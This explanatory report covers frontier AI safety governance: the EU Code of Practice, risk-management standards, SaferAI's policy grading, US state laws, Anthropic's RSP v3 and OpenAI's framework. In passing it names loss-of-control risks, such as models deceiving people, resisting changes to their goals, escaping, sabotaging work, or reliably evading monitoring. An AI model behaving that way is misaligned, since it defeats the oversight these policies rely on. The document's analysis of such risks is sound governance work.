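The developer must always have at least one tier defined above the one its model has reached. If the model reaches tier 3, for example, the developer has to define a fourth. Otherwise, a developer could pass its last threshold and have nothing left to test against. The developer must also say in advance what protections each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached.

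The developer can use another kind of criterion only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the fixed four. This exception matters for discrimination, because unfair scoring is a propensity and there may be no useful way to describe it as a level of ability.

Every decision needs a safety margin as well, because testers may have drawn out too little, the model may improve after the test, and users may get around the safeguards. Suppose testers estimate that beginners with the chat model would have a 6% chance of success, which is safely below the 10% limit of tier 2. If the developer thinks its tests could be missing half of the model's true effect, it should double the result:

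6% × 2 = 12%

The model then counts as tier 2. A developer that chose a factor of 1.5 would get 9%, and its model would stay in tier 1. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but sets no figure, so in a close case the size of the margin determines which protections apply.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may develop, sell or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must do whatever is necessary to make them acceptable, which may mean keeping the model off the market, restricting who can use it, or recalling it. It must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Everyone who signs this chapter accepts a condition for halting development, which some company policies lack. Crossing a tier does not trigger that condition automatically, because the company can still judge the risk acceptable if its safeguards are good enough.

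### Help with a weapon

The imagined company's chat page and its recruitment customers use the same model, but the two harms take very different paths through this process.

Help with growing a pathogen is on the fixed list, so the developer cannot argue at the outset that the risk is not systemic. The developer might begin with Karnofsky's scenario of an educated beginner. Testers then have to get as much help from the model as such a person could, and the developer places the model in a tier.

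If the model is in tier 2, the case for release depends on the safeguards, which must withstand deliberate attacks. The developer must also protect the weights. Samwald and colleagues say it must at least plan for thieves roughly equivalent to ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million. This is much more precise than most company policies. However, the requirement does not apply if the model is less capable than another model whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic deliberately left that kind of comparison with competitors out of its own policy.

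By the time the model goes on sale, the AI Office should have a report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report compares the risk with and without safeguards, describes how testers drew out the model's abilities, and includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. A company acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later.

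### A skewed shortlist

In the open search, the developer has to put discrimination in hiring on its first list of possible risks, because non-discrimination is one of the examples in the Code. The developer then checks this risk against the three essential characteristics.

Two of them are easy to satisfy. Unfair rejection harms a fundamental right, and if 40 employers use tools built on the model, the harm spreads along the value chain. It is much less clear whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer could exclude the risk on the grounds that simpler software has discriminated for years. CDT would reply that advanced models may be more prejudiced in some respects, and that employers trust them with decisions they would never give to a simpler program.

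If the developer accepts this argument, it writes no scenarios about hiring, runs no tests on CVs and sets no limit, and nothing in the chapter requires it to measure the gap.

If it decides the other way, it would have to test the model, perhaps on applications for several common jobs, and set a criterion such as the recruitment firm's 5-point limit. If the gap exceeded the limit, it would have to reduce the risk before releasing the model. This duty would protect applicants at every firm that uses the model, and it would apply well before the AI Act's rules for the recruitment tool itself come into force in December 2027.

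Developers may also have to reconsider a risk they have filtered out. Signatories must report serious incidents involving their models, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. They have 15 days from when they learn that their model was involved, or ten days if someone died. They must take these incidents into account the next time they search for risks. If courts repeatedly found that tools built on a model discriminated, its developer would find it harder to keep ruling out discrimination as a risk. But applicants usually don't know how a tool scored them, so many breaches will never be reported.

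### Where the seven requirements went

All seven of the EU expert group's requirements appear in the Safety and Security chapter, but most have a different role there. The table shows where each one appears.

| Requirement from 2019 | Where it appears in the chapter | What a developer must do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Loss of control is on the fixed list, and weak oversight is a source of risk | Always assess loss of control |
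| Technical robustness and safety | Unreliable performance is a source of risk, and safeguards must withstand attack | Make safeguards robust and protect the weights |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy is an example in the open search | Consider it, and go further only if it passes the filter |
| Transparency | Poor explainability is a source of risk, and developers report to the AI Office | Justify each release to the AI Office, and publish summaries where necessary |
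| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Discriminatory bias is a source of risk, and non-discrimination is an example in the open search | Consider it, and go further only if it passes the filter |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Society is one of the five types of risk, and the environment is an example | Consider it, and go further only if it passes the filter |
| Accountability | Named people must be responsible for risks, and the company reports serious incidents | Assign responsibility, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers |

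A source of risk is something that might give rise to a systemic risk, alone or together with other factors. The chapter lists 14 capabilities, ten propensities, and 13 other features of a model or its surroundings as possible sources. These include bias, unreliability and lack of explainability. The expert group had said that a system should be fair, whereas the Code treats unfairness as a possible cause of harm on a systemic scale. A developer whose model has all three faults breaks the chapter's rules only if they contribute to a systemic risk that the developer failed to deal with.

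This is a loss for anyone who wanted fairness to be a requirement in its own right, but the Code uses properties in a way that most frontier safety policies had not. For example, a developer assessing loss of control has to consider whether the model tends to deceive people or resist changes to its goals, as well as whether it can escape. A model that invents facts might also be more dangerous in a hospital or a power station than a developer would expect from its scores on a weapons test.

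On accountability, the expert group had wanted people harmed by a system to be able to get redress. The chapter instead makes the developer answer to its own board and to the AI Office, and it gives a rejected applicant no new right to complain or claim compensation.

### Who signed

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act duties the Code covers. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

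In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties, which the other two chapters cover.

The figure of 21 is a poor measure of how many companies follow the process described here, because the transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the safety chapter matters only to the few whose models pose systemic risk. A better measure is the number of signatories among the 12 companies with published frontier safety policies. Seven signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and Nvidia are not on the list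 of signatories, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

xAI accepted only the safety chapter, which is also the chapter closest to what companies were already doing. This is consistent with both the experts' hope that a familiar format would attract signatures and the critics' suspicion that the experts had obtained those signatures by leaving things out.

Outside organizations have also started to use the chapter as a reference. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on existing company policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the chapter's two routes for finding risks with the policies of developers such as Anthropic, Meta and xAI. In 2023, by contrast, governments learned from companies what a safety policy looked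 like.

### What the developer still decides

The biggest change from a company's own policy is that the developer no longer controls the list of risks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own policy, but it could not drop manipulation under the Code, because manipulation is one of the four fixed risks. A company must also justify its decisions to a regulator that sees the unredacted report. The Code states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the law.

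Within each subject, however, the developer makes most of the important choices. It writes the tiers, picks the tests, sets the safety margin and decides how much residual risk is acceptable. Two companies could get identical results for identical models, yet one could release its model and the other hold its back, and both might be following the Code. The recruitment firm has the same freedom under the AI Act.

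This flexibility is partly justified, because nobody knows the right threshold for help with a biological weapon, and a figure fixed in 2025 might soon have proved wrong. The AI Office could also learn from the reports which margins and tiers are reasonable, and demand better ones. But companies don't need the office's approval before releasing a model, and the office may not receive the report until the day the model goes on sale. The public sees even less, because a company has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

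The Code requires a developer to find each risk acceptable and also the "overall" systemic risk, though it barely discusses this second requirement. Assessing overall risk could help with harms that are tolerable individually but not together, which most company policies don't address. But the Code gives no method for adding a small chance of an epidemic to a larger chance of election interference, and it covers only one developer's models at a time.

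### What the filter may remove

The Code expands coverage of mass persuasion more than it does for any other harm that falls below company thresholds. A developer must now always assess it, at least when it involves deliberate manipulation of large numbers of people or of powerful people.

Whether the other harms count depends on how developers read the word "specific". Fake sexual images are the most likely to be excluded, because people can make them with software far less advanced than the models the Code covers. The same reasoning could also exclude discrimination and many breaches of privacy. A chatbot's part in a user's self-harm is less clear-cut. People confided in much simpler chatbots, but a model that remembers months of conversation and responds convincingly may influence them more. The Code also names public mental health as an example to consider.

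The filter also has a practical purpose, because without it the developer of a large model would have to assess nearly everything people can do with a computer and might give less attention to the weapons tests. But it sorts harms by whether a weaker model could also cause them, which has little to do with how much damage they do. A frontier model that millions of people use could spread an old kind of harm much further than older software did. The AI Act's definition includes reach, but reach counts only after a risk has met the test of being specific to high-impact capabilities.

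The AI Office could reduce the problem without rewriting the Code. Samwald and colleagues say that developers should resolve doubts about the list of risks in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk, and should follow any guidance from the Office. The Office could advise that a risk counts as specific to high-impact capabilities if those capabilities make it substantially worse or more widespread. A developer would then have to measure the bias in its model, or at least look for evidence of it, before deciding that the risk was not systemic.

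## From late 2025: Frontier policies measured against risk-management standards

Under the EU's Code of Practice, each developer chooses its own tiers, tests and safety margins. Banks, airlines and chemical plants face similar choices, and many follow general risk-management standards. If those standards also suited AI, one procedure might cover risks as different as a skewed shortlist and a small chance of an epidemic.

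### One cycle for any risk

The most general of these standards is ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which covers almost anything. An organisation first decides what to examine and which criteria to judge risks by. It then identifies its risks, analyses how likely and how serious they are, and compares the results with the criteria. If a risk is too high, the organisation treats it, for example by adding a safeguard or giving up the activity. Throughout, it consults the people concerned, keeps records and watches for changes that would require repeating the process.

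The recruitment firm could follow this cycle with its 5-point limit as the criterion, and the chat model's developer could use a limit on the chance of an attack. The procedure is the same for both because each organisation supplies its own criteria. ISO 31000 is guidance and sets no requirements, so auditors cannot certify anyone against it.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for AI management systems, while a companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on AI risks. An organisation that wants a certificate first decides which products and activities its management system will cover. Salesforce, for example, obtained a certificate for Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI. The organisation must assess how its AI could affect individuals, groups and society, as well as its own business. It must also compare its controls, such as data checks and information for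 users, with a list in the standard, and justify any listed controls it leaves out. Internal auditors then check whether people follow the system, senior managers review the results, and an outside certification body decides whether to issue the certificate.

Anthropic (2025) announced in January of that year that it had completed this process, and called itself one of the first frontier developers to do so. Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate. According to Anthropic, the certificate independently validates that the company has a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, with testing to verify that its systems "behave as intended".

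An auditor can check that such tests take place and that people act on the results, but the standard sets no pass mark for a model. A company could be certified whether it would accept one extra attack in a hundred years or one in a million years. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections four months later, an auditor could have checked whether the company had followed its own procedure, but the certificate was not evidence of what the model could do.

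Certifying AI systems themselves would require agreed ways of testing them. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* describes a new centre that wants its own testing laboratory and plans to draw on both AI standards. Any certification service it offers will need validated assessment methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

### Twelve policies and 65 criteria

Frontier safety policies are public, so outsiders can compare them with good practice in other dangerous industries. SaferAI, an AI risk-management nonprofit, did this for the twelve policies METR had compared. It published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025 and revised it in 2026.

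METR had recorded which elements each policy contained, while SaferAI graded how fully each policy met 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A policy scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher gave the initial scores in three of the four areas, and another did so in the fourth. Two more researchers reviewed all the scores. SaferAI published its reasons for each of the 780 scores.

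The four areas count equally. In the table, the "peer ceiling" is the score a hypothetical company would get if it copied the best existing policy on each criterion.

| Area | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Listing known risks, looking for new ones, working out how harm would occur | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
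| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards, checking that they work, monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks the decision, what outsiders learn | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less, and Cohere came last with 8%.

Governance has the highest ceiling, probably because companies can borrow its methods from other industries, but few have done so. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive in charge of risk, while the median score was zero. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Almost no policy addressed finding kinds of danger that nobody had listed yet, though signatories of the EU Code must now at least search for them.

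SaferAI graded whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so these percentages don't estimate safety. A company could earn a high score for a threshold set far too high to catch anything. SaferAI also graded only the policies. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but a company with excellent internal auditors would still have scored zero if its frontier policy left them out. A company could also earn credit for a promise it doesn't keep. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its policy had promised.

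SaferAI also had a stake in the results. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote the 2025 framework on which the study's benchmark is based, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its policy. SaferAI disclosed both facts. Small differences in rank mean little. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the published policies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

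Averaging the four areas can also hide a low score in one of them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all scored 21% on risk analysis, but Anthropic's overall score was about twice xAI's, mainly because of its governance and safeguards. A company can raise its average through good governance without making clear how much risk it has decided to accept.

### Pairing a danger with a control

The benchmark centers on a stricter form of if-then commitment. A company first states its risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm. It then chooses two measures, a key risk indicator for how dangerous the model is and a key control indicator for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching level, chosen to keep the residual risk within the tolerance. If the company can't reach that level of control, it pauses.

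Suppose the developer of the imagined chat model will accept one extra biological attack in 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year, and expects five people a year to attempt one. Its risk indicator is how much the model raises each person's chance of success in a laboratory test. Its control indicator is the share of would-be attackers who get past the safeguards. A simple model of the residual risk is:

residual risk = attempts per year × added chance of success × share who get past the safeguards

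If the model adds 10 percentage points to each attacker's chance, there would be 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 extra attacks a year without safeguards. The largest share that may get through is therefore:

0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

The table shows how the required control changes with the danger.

| Added chance of success | Extra attacks a year without safeguards | Share that may get past the safeguards |
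|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 0.001 | Everyone |
| 1 point | 0.05 | 1 in 50 |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 1 in 500 |

A tester now has a figure to check, whereas Anthropic's standard for Claude Opus 4, that an attacker should be unlikely to get all the help he needs, leaves much more to judgement. But the figure is hard to check. A red team would need about 1,500 independent attacks, all unsuccessful, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 500 get through, because the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of failed attempts. If 50 people a year might try, the limit falls to 1 in 5,000 and the red team needs 15,000 attacks. Security for the weights would need its own control indicator.

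The recruitment firm could write its rule the same way. If the model's raw scores produce a 12-point gap between men and women, the firm's correction has to remove at least 7 points to meet its 5-point limit. If it can't, the firm withdraws the tool.

This is the strongest argument for using risk management to join the two approaches, since one method can handle both harms. But a company that used it for both would have one limit in percentage points and another in attacks per thousand years, with no way to convert between them.

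### A shared minimum

Even if every company paired its indicators, each could choose a different risk tolerance. A company with weak thresholds could then release models faster while claiming that its commitments were much like its competitors', which would put pressure on those competitors to weaken their own thresholds.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common floor and a shared way of measuring it, though companies could still adopt stricter thresholds. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the unit would be expected harm. For each route to an attack, an assessor would multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. The assessor would do this with and without the model and take the difference.

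Suppose criminals attempt some crime 1,000 times a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 15%, the expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million.

The assessor then applies a multiplier for how the company releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the company's own servers, lower for access limited to vetted customers, and potentially higher for published weights. With made-up multipliers of 0.2 for vetted access and 3 for published weights, the same model would add $25 million or $375 million, respectively. A $100 million floor would therefore apply to public access or published weights, but not to vetted access.

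This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that safety depends on how people use a model. Safety still depends on the model's abilities, but also on who can use them.

Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks and found them only partly comparable. Google DeepMind's threshold of September 2025 and OpenAI's "High" level describe roughly the same harm. But Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's higher "Critical" level has no equivalent at the other two companies, and Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks.

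The cyber calculation is possible because cybercrime happens all the time, but the baseline is very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. The chances of success are even harder to estimate. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for these, and for the release multipliers, as illustrations that better evidence should replace.

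Many attacks succeed only if every stage does, so the assessor has to multiply the chances of success at each stage. A five-stage attack succeeds about 33% of the time if each stage works 80% of the time, and about 59% of the time if each stage works 90% of the time. A modest improvement in a model's skill at each stage could therefore nearly double the expected harm, and an assessor who slightly misjudges that skill could be wrong by a similar factor.

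For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical estimate, so their method could only identify what evidence was missing. For AI that automates AI research, they dropped expected harm and proposed measuring the rate of AI progress, establishing its normal trend, and checking whether a new model breaks that trend. Auditors could measure this, but the results would not show how much harm faster progress would cause.

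### Borrowing from aviation without the accidents

AI developers have no record of accidents like those that shaped safety in aviation and nuclear power. A precise risk tolerance may therefore look scientific but rest on guesses, such as the five attackers a year in the chat model example.

SaferAI responds that the lack of accidents makes advance planning more necessary, because if a harm may be irreversible, a company can't wait for experience to show where the limit should be. A company's choice of safeguards already implies a risk tolerance, so it may as well state the figure. Outsiders can then dispute it and notice if the company later relaxes it.

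The chance of a rare disaster can sometimes be estimated without counting past disasters. Nuclear engineers calculate the chance of a reactor meltdown largely from how often parts such as pumps and valves fail. An AI assessor could test how well a model performs each stage of an attack, or how often a filter fails. But unlike a mechanical failure, a filter failure can be caused by an attacker who studies the safety system and looks for a way around it.

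The reply justifies stating a risk tolerance, but it doesn't justify much confidence that a company is within it, because the number of attackers is still a guess. For the same reason, the calculation is a poor basis for telling the public that a model is as safe as an aircraft. It is still useful for comparing safeguards, because halving the share of attackers who get through halves the estimated risk, however many attackers there are.

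### A standards body without a government

A common minimum standard also needs a body to maintain it and check that companies meet it. In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a US-backed standards body for frontier AI, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He compared it to FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. The same month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on something similar.

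That agreement did not come. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) cited unnamed people who said the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

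Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to press reports, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies were still considering whether it should test models itself. Such a body could in principle adopt a shared floor like the one Anterola and colleagues propose, but it is unclear from the reports how it would enforce its rules. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. A purely voluntary body would have much less power over a member that rejected its findings.

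The standards body would have no power over a company that never joined. According to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that each company should take responsibility for its own products, and he reportedly advised President Trump against such a body. Companies that agree on limits together also need to avoid breaking competition law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a narrow exemption for coordination on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like an attempt to keep out competitors.

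No reliable report of a launch had appeared by 4 December 2026. The day before, officials met six companies, including Meta and the three planning the new body, to discuss a voluntary accord on AI safety that the companies had signed at the White House in September. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, so the auditors are due a month before the standards they might use.

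## 2026: Frontier policies become law and are rewritten

While companies were discussing a voluntary standards body, legislators were turning frontier safety policies into legal duties. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the research organisation GovAI, write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that company policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for the most advanced models. But in February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first of these policies, dropped its best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

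### Whose threshold does the law enforce?

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but leaves each developer to describe its own thresholds for when a model's abilities become too dangerous. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

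Suppose the developer of the imagined chat model sets its threshold at a 10% chance that a beginner succeeds in making a weapon. The developer would break the law if it ignored that threshold, but probably not if it had initially chosen 50%. It can also change the threshold later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own policies allowed it. The final RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead follows California's less strict approach. Illinois followed the same approach in SB 315 and added annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can find that a company has ignored its own policy, but would need an outside standard to show that the policy's thresholds are too lax.

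The EU doesn't set a capability threshold either. Developers write their own tiers under the Code of Practice, but the AI Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever their policies contain. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore challenge a threshold as too weak, whereas SB 53 doesn't clearly give California that power. By December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so it was too early to tell how strictly it would use them.

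Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks regulators find it much easier to require what companies already do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that much of the most promising regulation so far consists of requiring companies to have a policy of this kind, and that no law has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses. If he is right, the strength of these laws depends heavily on what companies are willing to promise.

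### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits that language. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises the four thresholds.

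| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as those for Claude Opus 4 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model significantly helps expert teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Apply protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
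| People rely on AI systems so heavily, and give them so much access, that sabotage could plausibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe | Report the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | Start ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and publish reports that outsiders review | Make a strong argument that states, insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

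Anthropic kept its existing protections and mainly changed the ones it would add as models improve. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong requirements and could relax them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker requirements and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix still contains two promises to delay development and release. Both concern models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will delay its own if necessary until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies in a close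 race with a careless competitor, the situation that worries Anthropic most.

The rewrite added two kinds of document. One, the Risk Report, is due every three to six months and assesses the risk from all of Anthropic's public models and from any internal model that could pose significant further risks. It must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within Anthropic's governance, must approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model as capable as those in the appendix and the company has removed important information from the public version. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review and approve the choice of reviewer, according to the policy's version history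 (Anthropic, 2026).

The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic calls public but not "hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method for bypassing its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to report such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with its 2026 bounty programmes. Having a clear target and a date seems to have got the work done, but Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had succeeded.

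### Racing, and not wanting to know

Anthropic's official reason for the rewrite is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains it somewhat differently. His main reason is that the old policy had design flaws. He also does not see the race as a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors may never take effect.

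One flaw in the old policy was that Anthropic would seriously harm itself by declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that this would happen within two years. The policy would then have required security against government-backed thieves, which Karnofsky believed the company could achieve in time only by pausing or slowing down to a similar degree. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

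Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

This problem could affect any if-then commitment, including a legally binding one. When a test result is close to a threshold, the size of the safety margin can determine whether the model counts as crossing it, and a company that would then have to stop selling its best model has a reason to prefer a small margin.

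A company can reduce this temptation by making the consequence milder, as Anthropic did, or by letting someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic writes in its policy that third-party governance of all frontier developers is probably the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's outside reviewers can criticise a Risk Report, but its chief executive and a designated officer normally make the final decision.

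Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot show that it is high. More than nine months after strengthening its protections for Claude Opus 4, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the weapons risk was high. He expects a company that pauses alone in this zone to look as if it is raising a false alarm.

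This is a good argument against expecting one company's pause to persuade others, but a weaker one against pausing, because the pause was mainly meant to avoid building or releasing something dangerous.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Version 2 of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

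In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic still broke its promises. The old exception covered an emergency that someone else had caused, whereas Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold. The competitor appendix restricts this only if Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead, which a company in a close race will rarely have.

Mowshowitz also cites what employees said about the policy. When a critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger responds that he had said only that the conditions were clear, not that the company would never change them. That is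 a fair reading of his one comment, but it does not address the other conversations Habryka describes. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Habryka calls it unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company to be held accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, but argues that outsiders now have less reason to believe its next commitment. After examining the new policy in detail, he describes it as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

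Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing anything like a Risk Report. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Keeping the promise and using the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that each new model added little risk, even when this was untrue. They therefore prefer an open admission to a promise the company would not keep.

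They do not think Anthropic had to give up so much, though. It could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, for example, or required board approval for models above a certain level of ability. They also note that the Risk Reports broadly resemble what SB 53 and the EU Code already require companies to report to the authorities. The Risk Reports therefore add less information than they seem to, though the public can read much more of them than of what companies send the authorities.

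Williams and Freund also argue that if the main problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Its chief executive did so in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation. He called for compulsory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, and for stronger risk assessments that include the models companies use internally, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He also announced delays to Anthropic's own models. The company had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Outsiders cannot enforce such a pause, but the delays show that a company may choose one anyway.

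### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI responded to the new laws by publishing a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, while the new document addressed specific legal obligations. The new framework is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework the company must write under the EU Code.

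OpenAI defines three tiers for each of three risks:

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps no more than public resources do, or gives material help with known methods | Adds little to what search engines offer, or gives experts minor help | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
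| 2 | Lets small groups attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks, and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring |
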